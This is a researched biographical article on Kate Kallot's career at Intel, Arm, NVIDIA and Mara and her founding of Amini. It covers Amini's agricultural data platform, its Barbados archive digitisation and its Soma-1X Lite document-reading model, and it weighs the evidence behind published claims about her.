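# Kate Kallot: From Intel, Arm and NVIDIA to Founding Amini

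## Who is Kate Kallot, and what did she do at Intel and Arm?

Kate Kallot is a French-Central African technologist who runs Amini, the Nairobi data and AI company she founded in 2022. In May 2018 she was a product marketing manager at Intel, the chipmaker, where she handled products for edge AI, which runs trained models on local devices such as cameras and drones instead of sending data to a distant server. By July 2020 she was a director at Arm, the British company that designs the processors in most mobile phones. She left Arm to run the emerging-markets business at NVIDIA, the AI chipmaker, and worked there before founding Amini.

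Kate Kallot was born in France and visited family in several African countries as a child, according to TIME's *Kate Kallot* (2023), a short profile published when she was 32. Monney-Maurial's *Kate Kallot* (2025) describes her as French-Central African and reports that she studied law and communication in France before moving into technology, but names no university and gives no dates. In *ML on the Edge Ep.5*, from a series by Edge Impulse, a company that makes machine learning tools for small devices, Kallot said in an interview that she turned towards Africa and emerging markets because of her career in technology, a wish to have an impact, and "my grandfather's journey and my family's story."

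### The biographical record

Much of what has been published about Kallot's years at Intel and Arm comes from a single text. It appears in One Young World's *Kate Kallot* (an organisation for young leaders), Milken Institute's *Kate Kallot* (an American think tank) and Africa CEO Forum's *Kate Kallot* (a business conference). The description of Amini varies slightly, from "an African startup" in One Young World's version to "a leading AI startup" in Africa CEO Forum's, but the lines about her earlier jobs are nearly identical. Conference organisers generally print what a speaker's office sends them, so these pages are probably one account of her career, most likely her own or her company's.

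According to that account, she "led the development" of Intel's Neural Compute Stick, a USB device for running neural networks, and at Arm she was "a pivotal figure" in TinyML, which is machine learning on very small, low-power chips. One Young World adds that the stick brought AI on small devices "to millions for the first time".

There are also a few interviews, mostly about Amini, and a handful of pages from the years when she held the jobs, including a conference programme and a list of award nominees. These older pages are short, but they are better evidence of her job at a given date because they list her title at the time rather than summarise her career.

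### How the Neural Compute Stick worked

A neural network is a large set of numbers that a computer adjusts, example by example, until the network gives good answers. This process, called training, takes a great deal of computation, so developers usually do it on powerful machines. Running the finished network on new data is called inference. Inference takes far less computation, but in 2017 it still took more than most small devices could manage at a useful speed.

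The usual workaround was to send the data to a server and wait for the answer. In its launch announcement for the stick, preserved in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Intel Democratizes Deep Learning Application Development*, Intel argued for running inference on the device instead, citing delay, power consumption and privacy. For instance, a drone heading for a tree cannot wait for a response from a data centre, and a home security camera that analyses its own pictures does not have to send them anywhere.

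The stick contained a Myriad 2, an image-processing chip built by Movidius. The chip could carry out more than 100 billion arithmetic operations a second on about one watt, which a USB port could supply. Intel lists its memory as four gigabits, or about half a gigabyte.

In outline, a developer using the stick first trained a neural network on an ordinary computer with a software framework called Caffe. Intel's tools then converted the trained network into a form that the Myriad 2 could run. The developer could see how each layer performed on the chip, which showed where to make changes, and could run scripts that compared the converted network's accuracy with the original's. The developer could then plug the stick into a much weaker machine, such as a Raspberry Pi (a cheap computer on a single circuit board). A program on that machine ran the network on the stick, without an internet connection.

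In InfoQ's *Q&A with Movidius, a Division of Intel*, Gary Brown, then Movidius's marketing director, said that the tools ran only on Ubuntu Linux and so far supported only the Caffe framework, and that the chip was meant mainly for vision rather than text or sound. He expected people to use the stick for research and prototypes, and gave robots, drones and security cameras as examples.

Movidius started the project and was still presenting the device under its own name in 2016, as the "Fathom Neural Compute Stick". The abstract for that demonstration, NeurIPS's *Movidius Fathom*, already describes the main features of the later product: the USB format, the Myriad 2 chip, power use of one watt and no external power supply. Movidius also promised support for three frameworks, two more than Intel offered at launch. Intel bought Movidius in the same year, as CIO Dive noted, and released the stick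 on 20 July 2017, according to AIwire's *Intel Rolls AI Toolkit* (2017). It cost $79, and Intel also sold it that week at a large computer vision conference in Honolulu.

The product had a fairly short life. Intel followed it with a faster second version and took the last orders for the original in October 2019. Intel scheduled the final shipments for April 2020 and ended technical support a year later.

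### What Kallot did on the project

The best evidence for her role is a conference programme. On 2 May 2018, at an AI conference in New York that Intel and the publisher O'Reilly ran, she gave a talk with Augustin Marty, the head of the image recognition company Deepomatic. The programme entry, *AI at the edge with Intel Movidius technology* (Kallot and Marty, 2018), lists her as Kathleen Kallot, a product marketing manager who "leads marketing and business enablement" for the Movidius neural compute platforms.

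Kathleen and Kate Kallot are almost certainly the same person, although this is an inference from matching details rather than a statement from her or Intel. The surname, employer and product are the same, and Kate is a common short form of Kathleen. The programme also describes her earlier work at Intel as building new businesses and "ecosystems" (the outside companies and programmers who make things with a firm's products) around connected devices, robotics, wearables, virtual reality and drones. The word "ecosystem" also appears in Kate Kallot's job title at Arm.

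The talk's subject gives some idea of what "business enablement" meant. A company that wanted to put a vision chip into a product would normally have had to design a custom circuit board, which is slow and expensive. With the stick, it could test the idea first. Kallot and Marty explained this to possible customers and presented a new Intel programme, "AI: In Production", for companies that wanted to turn a prototype into something they could sell.

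Other people led the engineering. The speaker's note for *Rethinking Deep Learning* (Crews, 2018) lists Darren Crews, a principal engineer at Intel, as the stick's lead system architect, responsible for how the parts of the system fit together. Two months later Ashish Pai gave a talk with the same title (Pai, 2018), which lists him as the stick's platform director and a senior director in Intel's Neural Compute Program. Remi El-Ouazzane was the general manager of Movidius.

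Even the marketing had more than one person in charge. Brown was managing product marketing for Movidius in the summer of 2017, about nine months before Kallot's talk. Brown worked in Intel's New Technology Group and Kallot in its Artificial Intelligence Product Group, so Kallot may have taken over some of Brown's work after a reorganisation, or the two may have worked side by side. An engineer called Ashwin Vijayakumar led the online developer community.

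The New York programme calls Kallot "an entrepreneur, developer, maker, and innovator" who believes that anyone can create innovative products with the right tools. Intel described Vijayakumar in almost the same words when advertising an online seminar, so the line looks like stock text that the team shared. It is weak evidence about what either of them did, and the word "developer" is not enough to show that Kallot helped build the device.

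Whether Kallot led the development of the stick depends on what "development" means. If it means designing the hardware and software, the evidence suggests that other people led it. Movidius had a working version in 2016, before the device became an Intel product, and according to her own 2018 biography, Kallot's earlier jobs were elsewhere in Intel. If it means developing a market (finding companies to use the stick and helping them build with it), the claim fits her job title well. Most readers of a speaker biography will assume the first meaning, which overstates what the older pages support. However, the New York programme dates from ten months after the launch, so she could have had a different and broader role in the months before July 2017.

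The claim that the stick was a world first comes from Intel's launch announcement. The figure of "millions" is harder to defend. When Intel announced the second version, in a text that TechPowerUp reproduced, it credited the first with a community of "tens of thousands of developers", more than 700 developer videos and dozens of research papers. Intel was promoting a new product and had every reason to give the largest number it could.

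The gap may exist because somebody applied a figure for the chip to the stick. According to the summary of Pai's talk, the same type of Movidius chip was inside millions of security cameras, drones and industrial machines. "Millions" could also refer to people who used products that developers had first tried out on the stick, though nobody seems to have counted them.

### Arm and TinyML

Kallot's next employer, Arm, designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies, which make the chips. Many of these chips are microcontrollers, the simple one-chip computers inside thermostats, toys, watches and factory sensors. Arm describes TinyML as the work of making machine learning efficient enough to run on microcontrollers that use only a few milliwatts, some of them no bigger than a grain of rice. The Neural Compute Stick needed a few hundred times as much power. At a few milliwatts,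 a sensor running on a small battery can detect a particular spoken word or an unusual vibration in a motor.

The network has to be tiny too. Developers shrink it by storing its numbers less precisely and removing the parts that contribute least, then check that it still works well enough for the task.

Arm had a commercial interest in this because billions of small devices already ran on its designs. But people who program microcontrollers often know little about machine learning, and machine learning specialists have seldom worked with half a megabyte of memory or less. Brown had described much the same two groups as the intended buyers of the Neural Compute Stick. Bringing them together is a typical job for developer relations, the part of a technology company that helps outside programmers learn its products and build on them. A developer relations team writes tutorials, gives talks,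 shares sample code and tells the company's engineers what people find difficult.

Kallot worked in this field at Arm. VentureBeat's *Announcing nominees for the second annual Women in AI Awards* (2020) listed her among the nominees in July 2020, with the title "Director, AI Ecosystem and Developer Relations". VentureBeat's *Women in AI Awards 2020 winners* (2020) gave the same title and named her the winner of the Rising Star prize. The role was more senior than her position as product marketing manager two years earlier, but the work was similar, since at both companies her job was to get other people to build things with the company's technology.

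Her day-to-day work is less clear, but Arm's activities at the time suggest what the post could involve. In June 2020 Arm and its AI partners began a series of online talks for software developers, held every other week and recorded for YouTube. The first six were about TinyML and included practical instruction on running machine learning on a microcontroller from the chipmaker NXP. The speakers came from Arm and partner companies, including NXP and Edge Impulse, whose chief executive, Zach Shelby, would later interview Kallot about Amini. Such a series is standard developer relations work, and it started a month before VentureBeat listed her as a director in that area. It is unclear whether she organised it, approved it or had nothing to do with it.

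This makes "pivotal" difficult to judge. She held a senior post with responsibility for AI developers, at a company whose chip designs TinyML depended on, while the field was still young. Somebody in that position could well have had a lot of influence, perhaps by spreading TinyML rather than doing the technical work. But a job title shows only that she had the opportunity. Better evidence would be a programme she set up, or an account of her contribution from someone who worked on TinyML at the time. Edge Impulse would have been well placed to provide such an account, but the extracts it published from Shelby's interview are about Africa, start-ups and satellites. For now, "a director at Arm who worked with AI developers" is a safer description.

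Her exact dates at Arm are also uncertain. She joined after May 2018, was there in July 2020, and had moved to NVIDIA before she founded Amini in 2022.

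## What did Kallot do at NVIDIA?

NVIDIA's main products are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that are well suited to training neural networks because they carry out many calculations at once. These chips are useful only to people who can write software for them, so NVIDIA sells more of them where programmers know its tools. Those programmers also tend to stay with NVIDIA, because switching to a rival's chips can mean rewriting their code.

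In slides for a speech in April 2021, NVIDIA called itself "a computing platform" and counted 2.5 million developers. Few of them lived in the emerging markets that Kallot dealt with. In *AI Gone Global*, a post she wrote for the company's blog after a conference that month, she said NVIDIA's developer programme had "tens of thousands" of members in those markets, which is at most 4% of the total. She estimated that the markets had about 3 million developers altogether.

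### The job and its title

Kallot was NVIDIA's head of emerging areas. In her blog biography, NVIDIA describes her as overseeing "ecosystem, strategic alliances and developer relations" for emerging markets, segments and use cases. "Emerging" therefore covered new uses of AI as well as poorer countries. For example, Wei Xiao, who had led a team of AI engineers and evangelists at Arm, worked on both emerging markets and emerging technologies at NVIDIA, according to *Wei Xiao*, a conference biography from Applied Machine Learning Days.

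TIME described the job differently in 2023, writing that Kallot "ran AI chipmaker Nvidia's emerging-markets business". Running a business usually means being responsible for its sales, but NVIDIA's description mentions neither sales nor revenue, and her blog posts are about training, conferences, start-ups and developer groups. TIME's phrase is reasonable shorthand if "business" means NVIDIA's activities in those countries, though it leaves out the part of the job that had nothing to do with geography. UBS, the Swiss bank, used almost the same words in a later profile, probably because it drew on TIME or on the same biography.

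Speaker biographies from Africa CEO Forum and One Young World credit Kallot with leading "global developer relations and expansion into emerging markets". This could be read to mean that she ran developer relations for the whole company. NVIDIA's description limits her role to emerging areas, so "developer relations in emerging markets around the world" would be more accurate.

### When she joined and left

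Kallot moved from Arm to NVIDIA between July 2020 and spring 2021, when NVIDIA published a post under her name about a conference that opened on 12 April 2021.

She most likely left NVIDIA in the first five months of 2022. *Inside NVIDIA plans to develop Africa's AI ecosystem*, an article from early that year on the African technology news site TechCabal, still gave her NVIDIA job title, although it drew on a speech from the previous September. She next worked at Mara, a cryptocurrency start-up. TechCabal and VentureBeat both named her as one of Mara's leading executives when they reported its $23 million funding round, which *Coinbase- and FTX-backed Mara launches crypto wallet for sub-Saharan Africa* (Schwartz, 2022) dates to May. She therefore spent less than two years at NVIDIA, and possibly less than one.

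Some later accounts omit Kallot's job at Mara, between NVIDIA and Amini. Ma (2025), in *AI and tech are potentially the biggest equalizers Africa has ever seen*, gives the right year but writes that Kallot left NVIDIA in 2022 to start Amini.

According to TechCabal's *Mara hires ex-Apple executive as Chief Marketing Officer*, Kallot and three others founded Mara in April 2021, the same month as the NVIDIA conference. She may have helped set it up while working at NVIDIA, or Mara may have given her the title of co-founder when she joined later. Both are common at start-ups.

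### Emerging Chapters

The best-documented programme from Kallot's time at NVIDIA is Emerging Chapters, which the company launched in 2021 to support groups of developers in emerging markets. According to TechCabal, Kallot reasoned that large technology companies drove AI in the United States, government investment drove it in China, and laws such as the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, drove it in Europe. In Africa, she argued, progress came from individual developers, local communities and start-ups. The comparison is rough, since a privacy law restricts AI developers at least as much as it drives them, but it explains why NVIDIA chose to work through existing groups.

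*Wonders of the world* (Kallot, 2021), a blog post of 7 October, describes how the programme worked. Developer communities joined as groups, and their members could then take selected courses from NVIDIA's Deep Learning Institute for free, either at their own pace or with an instructor. Anyone who completed a course could receive a certificate to show to employers. NVIDIA also offered the groups technical tools and joint publicity.

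In a later post under Kallot's name, NVIDIA listed access to its developer programme among the benefits, but anyone could already join that programme for free. The free courses were probably worth more than this access.

Help with computing power is harder to measure. TechCabal reported that NVIDIA shipped hardware to the communities, but neither TechCabal nor Kallot gave quantities. In *NVIDIA Features Tools, Training and Education for African Developers* (2021), an article in the African technology magazine Synapse, NVIDIA suggested that learners use cloud services. These let learners work on distant computers instead of buying their own, though somebody still has to pay for the service and the internet connection.

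*Investing in Developer Communities Across Africa*, a guest post by Michael Young on NVIDIA's developer site, describes live online classes for members of Python Ghana, a programmers' group he co-founded. Members learned to predict when machines will fail, spot anomalies in data and speed up data analysis with RAPIDS, a set of NVIDIA software tools. One participant, Kwodwo Graham, reported loading more than 58 million rows of data in two seconds with a RAPIDS tool, compared with 30 seconds using pandas, a standard free alternative. RAPIDS gets its speed from NVIDIA's GPUs, so the training also benefited NVIDIA by giving programmers who liked the results a reason to want its chips. Young quoted only satisfied participants, so his post is little evidence of how many people finished the courses or used what they learned at work.

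Kallot's team was open about the commercial purpose. "This program is not about charity, it's about innovation and business," said Amulya Vishwanath, a strategic programme lead on the team, in Kallot's October post.

By then more than 30 African groups had joined, seven of them founded by women. Kallot did not say how many countries they came from, but the groups NVIDIA named came from at least five: Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. They included Zindi, a platform for data science competitions, and N.E.R.D. Ethiopia, a youth centre with a workshop for AI research. NVIDIA was also starting to expand the programme to Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia.

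Two projects came from tinyML Kenya, a community that works on the kind of small-device AI Kallot had promoted at Arm. Its developers were building systems to monitor wildlife with the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer that can run AI models on the spot. Clinton Oduor, a computer science student who led the group, also worked with its members on Makini, a low-cost device that teaches children in remote areas through speech, without an internet connection. TechCabal reported that Kallot cited Oduor as an example of the programme's progress. Oduor called joining it "game-changing" and said that members had met industry leaders and earned certificates. It is less clear how much NVIDIA contributed to either project, or whether the group would have built them anyway.

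### Registrations for GTC

In April 2021, NVIDIA's main developer event, the GPU Technology Conference (GTC), held its first series of sessions on AI in emerging markets. Kallot reported the response in *AI Gone Global*. More than 20,000 people from 95 countries in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East registered, about a tenth of all sign-ups. Compared with the previous spring, registrations rose sixfold from Latin America, tenfold from the Middle East and nearly thirtyfold from Africa. More than 1,300 people registered from Nigeria alone.

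African registrations for the next GTC, held that November, tripled compared with April, according to the post NVIDIA published under Kallot's name. Nigeria had the third-highest number of registrations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, ahead of France, Italy and Spain. Egypt came sixth, Tunisia seventh, Ghana ninth, South Africa eleventh and Kenya twelfth.

Kallot gave no African total for any of these conferences, so the growth is hard to interpret. Since African registrations in April 2021 were only part of the 20,000 or so, a thirtyfold rise means there were at most about 700 a year earlier, and probably far fewer. Growth from such a low base can look spectacular, so the later tripling, which started from at least 1,300, is more impressive. If Nigeria grew at the same rate as the rest of the continent, it had about 4,000 registrations in November. Its rank is also striking, although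 Nigeria has more people than France, Italy and Spain combined.

Registration was free and the conference was online, so people could sign up in a few minutes without committing to attend. The registration counts are good evidence that many African developers had heard of GTC and wanted access to it, but they do not show how many watched a session, learned something or went on to use NVIDIA's products.

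Kallot described the April figure differently over the year, and the version in her first post is the safest to use. In that post she counted "registrants" for the whole conference, including developers, policymakers and researchers. In October she wrote that over 20,000 developers from emerging markets had "tuned in". That autumn she also told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that more than 20,000 developers had signed up for the emerging-markets track.

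It is also uncertain how much of the growth was due to her team. Kallot gave much of the credit to the free online format, since visa problems and the cost of flights and hotels had kept many Africans away from conferences in North America. Sessions featuring African founders and community leaders may also have helped, as may her team's contacts with local groups. Nobody has published figures that separate these causes.

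### Governments, universities and the United Nations

One Young World credits Kallot with "significant collaborations with the UN". This most likely refers to the United AI Alliance, which ITWeb's *Environmental start-up Amini Corp raises $2m* (2023) names as one of the initiatives she "spearheaded". A TechCrunch interview that Amini reprinted also mentions her work with the alliance.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Africa led the alliance together with NVIDIA and the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network that promotes better public data. Levene wrote in *UN Economic Commission for Africa Engages NVIDIA to Boost Data Science*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, that national statistical offices in ten African countries would receive powerful workstations and free training, and that the alliance would connect them with local developers. Future Tech, an American technology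 supplier, paid for the equipment. The plan started with Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and Sierra Leone.

The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data reports that Ghana's statistical service has since used the workstations to process census data. The service has also trained a model to assign businesses to standard industry categories based on short descriptions, work that staff previously did by hand.

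Kallot's part in this is harder to establish. Levene did not mention her and quoted Keith Strier, NVIDIA's vice-president for work with national governments. But Levene was writing shortly before a GTC in September 2022, after Kallot had left NVIDIA, and the Global Partnership dates the collaboration to 2021, when Kallot still worked there. Levene also described the alliance as an extension of work that included Emerging Chapters. Kallot could well have helped to start the alliance, but the word "spearheaded" appeared in an article about Amini's fundraising and may be Amini's own wording.

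Vishwanath, in *The Bright Continent*, summarised a speech that Kallot gave to an online audience of 10,000 at AI Expo Africa, a trade show, in September 2021. Kallot named Makerere University in Uganda and the universities of Stellenbosch and Cape Town in South Africa among the institutions whose researchers used NVIDIA's GPUs. Their researchers' use of GPUs does not necessarily mean that her team trained their students.

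### NVIDIA's work in Africa after she left

NVIDIA had already hired a specialist for Africa, Fatima Tambajang, who joined in 2021 and became head of developer relations for the continent, according to Pontié (2025) in *Fatima Tambajang*. Her time at the company probably overlapped with Kallot's, but her job was narrower, since Kallot's also covered other emerging markets and new uses of AI. Amulya Vishwanath took on part of Kallot's wider role at some point, since *Amulya Vishwanath*, a Girl Geek X speaker biography, lists her as head of developer relations for emerging markets.

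Tambajang has worked with start-ups as well as programmers. She manages the African and Middle Eastern side of Inception, NVIDIA's free support programme for young AI companies. *Q&A*, Kuuire's interview with Tambajang and NVIDIA, reported that Inception had close to 300 African members, which could get free credits for Deep Learning Institute courses. NVIDIA had also started a network that offered student groups training and practical projects, much as Emerging Chapters had for developer communities.

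The training targets have since grown. In September 2024, the Deep Learning Institute opened a centre in Sousse, Tunisia, to train 100,000 African developers over three years, Pontié reported. Under a US government partnership, NVIDIA also promised developing countries training, hardware and software grants, and credits for renting GPUs, according to Berry's *NVIDIA Partners for Globally Inclusive AI in US Government Initiative*.

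OkayAfrica's *Africa Is Expanding Its Reach in Artificial Intelligence* covered NVIDIA's more recent plan to build Africa's first "AI factory", a data centre full of chips for training and running AI models. Its partner is Cassava Technologies, the company of the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa. Developers could then use powerful GPUs in Africa without waiting for hardware to be shipped.

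## Why did Kallot found Amini, and what has the company become?

Kallot moved from New York to Nairobi in 2022, a step she calls a "leap of faith", according to *Spotlight on Amini* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026), a newsletter article about her company. The article links the move to Amini, but she may have moved for her previous job at Mara, the cryptocurrency start-up where she worked after NVIDIA. VentureBeat described Mara as based in Lagos and Nairobi. BitKE, a Kenyan cryptocurrency news site, reports that she ran Mara's token, community and developer relations.

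Kallot has given two accounts of why she started Amini. In a TechCrunch interview that Amini reprinted, she said a work presentation about natural capital (the economic value of resources such as soil, forests and water) made her think about using her AI experience to fill gaps in African environmental data. She told another reporter, in an article Amini also reprinted, that she saw the size of the gap during that year's UN climate conference and founded the company in December. The accounts are compatible, since the presentation could have interested her in the problem before the conference led her to act on it. According to the American magazine Worth, she named the company after the Swahili word for "believe".

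The best-supported founding date is December 2022, which comes from Kallot and fits TechCrunch's description of a "six-month-old startup" in May 2023. TIME and the company also give 2022. NewSpace Index's *Amini* (2023), an entry in a database of satellite companies, gives 2023, probably because Amini first announced funding that year. Amini was incorporated in Delaware, but all eight of its employees worked in Nairobi in May 2023.

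### How the first product worked

Amini's first product was software that combined existing data about African land. It started with free satellite images from NASA's Landsat and the European Space Agency's Sentinel programmes. Amini added weather data, sensor readings and data its customers already held. It also used research findings and checks on the ground, according to Space in Africa's *Climate Data Startup Amini Raises USD 4 Million in Seed Funding* (2023).

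The software had to match these sources to the same piece of land and the same dates, because a satellite image is a grid of squares while a weather station measures conditions at a single point. Machine learning models could then estimate things that none of the sources measured directly. For example, in an interview reprinted by Amini as *The Africa-Centric Approach at the Heart of Kate Kallot’s Bold Vision*, Kallot described a model that predicted a small farm's harvest of maize, rice or wheat during the season. Such a model usually learns by comparing images and weather from past seasons with the harvests that followed.

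Customers received the results through an API, a connection that lets one company's software request data from another's. Kallot's slides, *Climate Smart Supply Chains Using Data and AI* (2023), list uses "from yield prediction to risk analysis". She told TechCrunch that the platform held almost 20 years of historical data and received new data every two weeks.

Kallot argued that Landsat and Sentinel images were good enough for a huge American farm with one crop, but not for small African farms that mix several. Digitalic's *La ribellione dell'AI Africana e i satelliti che non ti vedono* (2026), an Italian magazine article about her, describes an African field as a single confused pixel in a Landsat image. That description exaggerates the problem for most fields. A standard Landsat pixel is 30 metres across, so a one-hectare field covers about 11 pixels, although many of them will also include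 part of a neighbour's land. A field of a tenth of a hectare would cover about one pixel.

TechCrunch and TIME both reported that Amini's data went down to the square metre, but even Sentinel's sharpest pixels cover 100 square metres. Amini would have needed sharper images, ground sensors or statistical estimates to produce data that detailed. The figure may describe how finely the platform divided its maps rather than how finely it measured the land.

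### Pricing insurance for a small farm

Amini's first customers were agricultural insurers. Kallot said that smallholder farmers make up 60% of Africa's population and that only 20% of them have access to insurance. This is partly because sending someone to inspect a small farm can cost more than the farmer pays for the policy.

In an invented example, an insurer offers to pay a farmer $100 if a severe drought hits her maize. Historical data show droughts that bad in two of the past 20 years, so the insurer expects to pay out one year in ten, or $10 a year on average. It might charge $13 to cover its costs and make a profit. Without the data, it would have to guess at the risk, and would probably charge much more or refuse to sell the policy. The data can also show whether a drought has happened, which lets the insurer pay without visiting the farm.

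This approach has weaknesses. One more drought in those 20 years would have raised the expected cost by half, and climate change makes past weather a poorer guide to the future. A farmer can also lose her crop to pests in a year when rainfall looks normal and receive nothing. Insurers call this mismatch between losses and payouts basis risk, and better local data can reduce it but not remove it.

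Kallot's business plan relied on selling the same data several times. She estimated that food and drink companies tracing their supply chains could use 80 to 90% of what Amini collected for insurers, and that governments could use it to study the effects of farming. International customers paid a flat fee "in the multi-millions" for two years of access, while African customers paid lower introductory prices. She said Amini's pricing was cheaper than that of Planet Labs, a satellite company that, according to TechCrunch, charged $15 per square kilometre.

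If those fees were in dollars, a single international contract would have brought in at least as much as Amini's first funding round. In 2023 Kallot expected the company to become profitable within one to two years. Amini does not appear to have published any results since.

### Investors, partners and the planned satellites

Pale Blue Dot, a European climate fund, led Amini's $2 million pre-seed round, a start-up's small first investment. The round closed in March 2023, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Amini closes $4m Seed Funding Round*, and Amini announced it that May. A $4 million seed round followed on 30 November 2023, led by Salesforce Ventures and Female Founders Fund. SDGCounting and Kickert still put Amini's disclosed funding at about $6 million in November 2026, so there has probably been no later public round.

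Kallot would not name any customers in May 2023. By November, the insurance group Aon was a customer, according to Rainbow's report for the trade publication SpaceNews, *Amini raises $4 million for Africa-focused environmental constellation*. In a post dated 9 January 2024, Amini publicised a collaboration with Aon and the African Development Bank to promote regenerative agriculture, or farming that restores the soil. These were impressive partners for a company with 16 employees. The post does not establish how many farmers the collaboration reached or whether it changed how they farmed.

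Amini also intended to use the seed money to help put its own satellites into orbit. Rainbow reported that the company planned to launch the first in early 2025 and wanted at least six, which would give it more precise information about African land than the public satellites could. NewSpace Index listed the project as "prototype development" in December 2023, with no satellites launched.

Amini seems to have dropped its plan to launch satellites. There is no sign of a launch, and its description of itself in November 2026 does not mention them. Money may have been one reason, because $6 million would have had to cover the satellites, their launches and the staff.

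### The move to government data systems

Via Satellite (2023) described Amini as a company that wanted to help multinationals make their supply chains less harmful to the environment. Amini (2026) now describes its business as "sovereign AI infrastructure for the Global South". "Sovereign" here means that a country has and controls its own computers, connections and data systems. Amini says it supplies data centres small enough to ship in a container, internet connections, tools for digitising paper records, and AI applications that use the results.

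Amini's public image seems to have changed later than its work. In January 2026, Kallot said that Amini had been working with the government of Barbados for more than two years, so the project began by early 2024 at the latest, around the time of the satellite announcement. Yet in May 2025 the podcast ACM ByteCast introduced Amini as an AI company focused on Africa's lack of data. The episode description listed climate and agriculture as key areas in which Amini collected data, and mentioned its partnerships with private companies but not its work for governments. The biography published by One Young World combines elements of the old business and the new, giving Amini's product as "data infrastructure for Africa and the Global South" and its purpose as the regeneration of natural capital.

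The new business partly resembles the old one. Kallot said in 2023 that she wanted to build data infrastructure that other companies could use for their own services, and she already saw governments as customers. She also said that Amini would focus on Africa first and would probably enter other regions through local partners, so it is more surprising that its best-known government project is in the Caribbean.

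### Barbados

Kallot says she had fifteen minutes to pitch the project to Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, from a car racing to an event. Mottley answered "Build it," according to Kallot's account, which SDGCounting and Kickert retell. Amini first had to build a way to read the country's old paper documents.

Those documents include records from the 1660s onwards and a large collection about the transatlantic slave trade. English colonists settled the island in 1627 and turned it into a sugar economy that relied on enslaved Africans. The historian Inniss (2026) explains in *One British Archive* that the surviving records document sales of people and land as well as laws and policies. Some enslaved people appear in the records by name and others only in fragments. A searchable archive could help their descendants trace their families, one of the aims of the government's digitisation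 programme, Reclaiming Our Atlantic Destiny (ROAD).

Mottley announced ROAD in 2021, about a year before Amini was founded, so Amini joined a project that was already under way. The national archives department had run its own digitisation projects even earlier. ROAD has also paid for training in handling, conserving and scanning old documents.

On 18 June 2024, a fire reportedly caused by lightning destroyed most of one block of the archives, which held records of parish government, the city council and hospitals. Staff froze damaged documents to preserve them until they could extract what was still readable. The culture minister, Shantal Munro-Knight, said in Nation News' *Minister* (2025) that digitisation was going well but that officials were still working out how much they had lost for good.

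It is unclear exactly how much Amini has digitised. The company says its model processed "millions of government records" in the year before November 2026, and mentions cabinet papers and historical archives, but does not say how many records came from the slavery collection. A "record" could be a page, a whole document or one line in a register, and "processed" may not mean that an archivist has checked the result. Jonathan Reid, the technology minister, says citizens and public servants use the information every day, but gives no usage figures.

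Brathwaite (2026) reports in *Govt deepens digital sovereignty drive with AI partnership* that the project extends beyond archives. In January 2026 the Barbados government and Amini launched a 12-week fellowship in which ten young people would learn to digitise government data. Kallot said that much of this data was scattered across paper files, spreadsheets and PDFs. Amini was also building AI models suited to the country and an AI workspace for civil servants that would run on local data. Kallot said that Amini was already deploying small data centres, but that Barbados's own computing resources were still to come. Reid likewise said the partnership was "going to be building" data centres and high-performance computers.

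Inniss is more critical of the digitisation effort, though she criticises the government and ROAD rather than Amini's software. She points out that a digital file cannot replace an original document, and that files also decay or become unreadable as technology changes. Barbados has underfunded its archives for decades, and she wants the official report on the fire to consider whether technology projects diverted money from protecting the paper. As of February 2026, the government had neither published that report nor clearly explained how it would move, conserve and digitise the records or what income would pay for the work.

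She is also concerned about storage. ROAD's premises are near the harbour, where some heritage specialists fear a storm surge or tsunami, and a proposed temporary centre would be a fabric structure that might not survive a severe hurricane. These objections matter even if Amini's software works perfectly, because it can only read documents that survive until someone scans them.

### Botswana and the Central African Republic

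In Botswana, Amini is digitising geological maps and mineral records that exist only on paper. This is closer to the company's original subject, since old surveys are also data about land. They could help a government negotiate with mining companies, because they may show where earlier geologists found minerals and where nobody has looked. Amini has not said how many maps there are or when it expects to finish.

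The Central African Republic, where Kallot has family, is next. Amini says only that the work there will "follow", not which records it will cover. Goodtech's *Soma-1X Lite* (2026), an article on a French technology site, implies that Amini has already deployed its model on geological records in both countries, which goes further than the company's announcement. Mara, Kallot's previous employer, became the Central African Republic's official cryptocurrency partner in 2022, soon after the country made Bitcoin legal tender.

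### Soma-1X Lite

On 25 November 2026 Amini released Soma-1X Lite, the AI model that came out of this work. *Soma* means "read" in Swahili. The model has two billion parameters, which is small by current standards. "We asked how small we could build," Kallot said. Soma-1X Lite is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

The model converts an image of a page into structured text in one pass. It finds the blocks of text, works out their reading order, and transcribes them. It turns tables into HTML, the language of web pages, so that each number stays in the right row and column. It turns formulas into LaTeX, a standard format for mathematics. A government can then search the text or load the tables into a database.

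Soma scored 84.7 on olmOCR-Bench, a public test of how well software reads documents, maintained by the Allen Institute for AI. It consists of thousands of pass-or-fail checks on individual pages, such as whether a certain sentence appears in the output or whether two passages are in the right order. The score is roughly the percentage of checks a model passes, averaged over several types of document. CodeSOTA's *LightOnOCR-2-1B*, a page of benchmark results for another model, shows that these types include scientific papers, old scans of mathematics, tables and pages with several columns.

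Amini announced that Soma "outperforms frontier models" on this test, naming Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had stronger models by that month, so the comparison does not show that Soma beats the best models available. It is still useful for a government choosing a cheap model to read millions of pages.

Soma's score is good for its size but not a record, and other small open models are close competitors. *LightOnOCR* (Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin, 2026) presented a model that scored 83.2 with half as many parameters as Soma. *RIP Commercial OCR. An Open-Source Model Just Topped Every Benchmark* (Pandey, 2026) reported that Chandra OCR 2, which has twice as many parameters as Soma and came out months earlier, scored 85.9.

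The benchmark is also weak evidence of how well the model reads a damaged seventeenth-century ledger. Amini says that faded ink and handwritten notes from Barbados shaped Soma's training, but it also lists historical and handwritten archives, maps, forms and registries as goals for the next release. The current version therefore probably still reads some of these materials poorly, and they are the ones that matter most in Barbados and Botswana.

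Amini tested African languages separately, on 435 pages in ten languages, including Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa and Wolof. Soma got 2.9% of characters wrong on average, or about 58 on a page of 2,000 characters. This was the lowest error rate of the five open models compared. Most searches would still work, but a single wrong character in a name or date could matter a great deal in a land registry, so people would need to check important entries.

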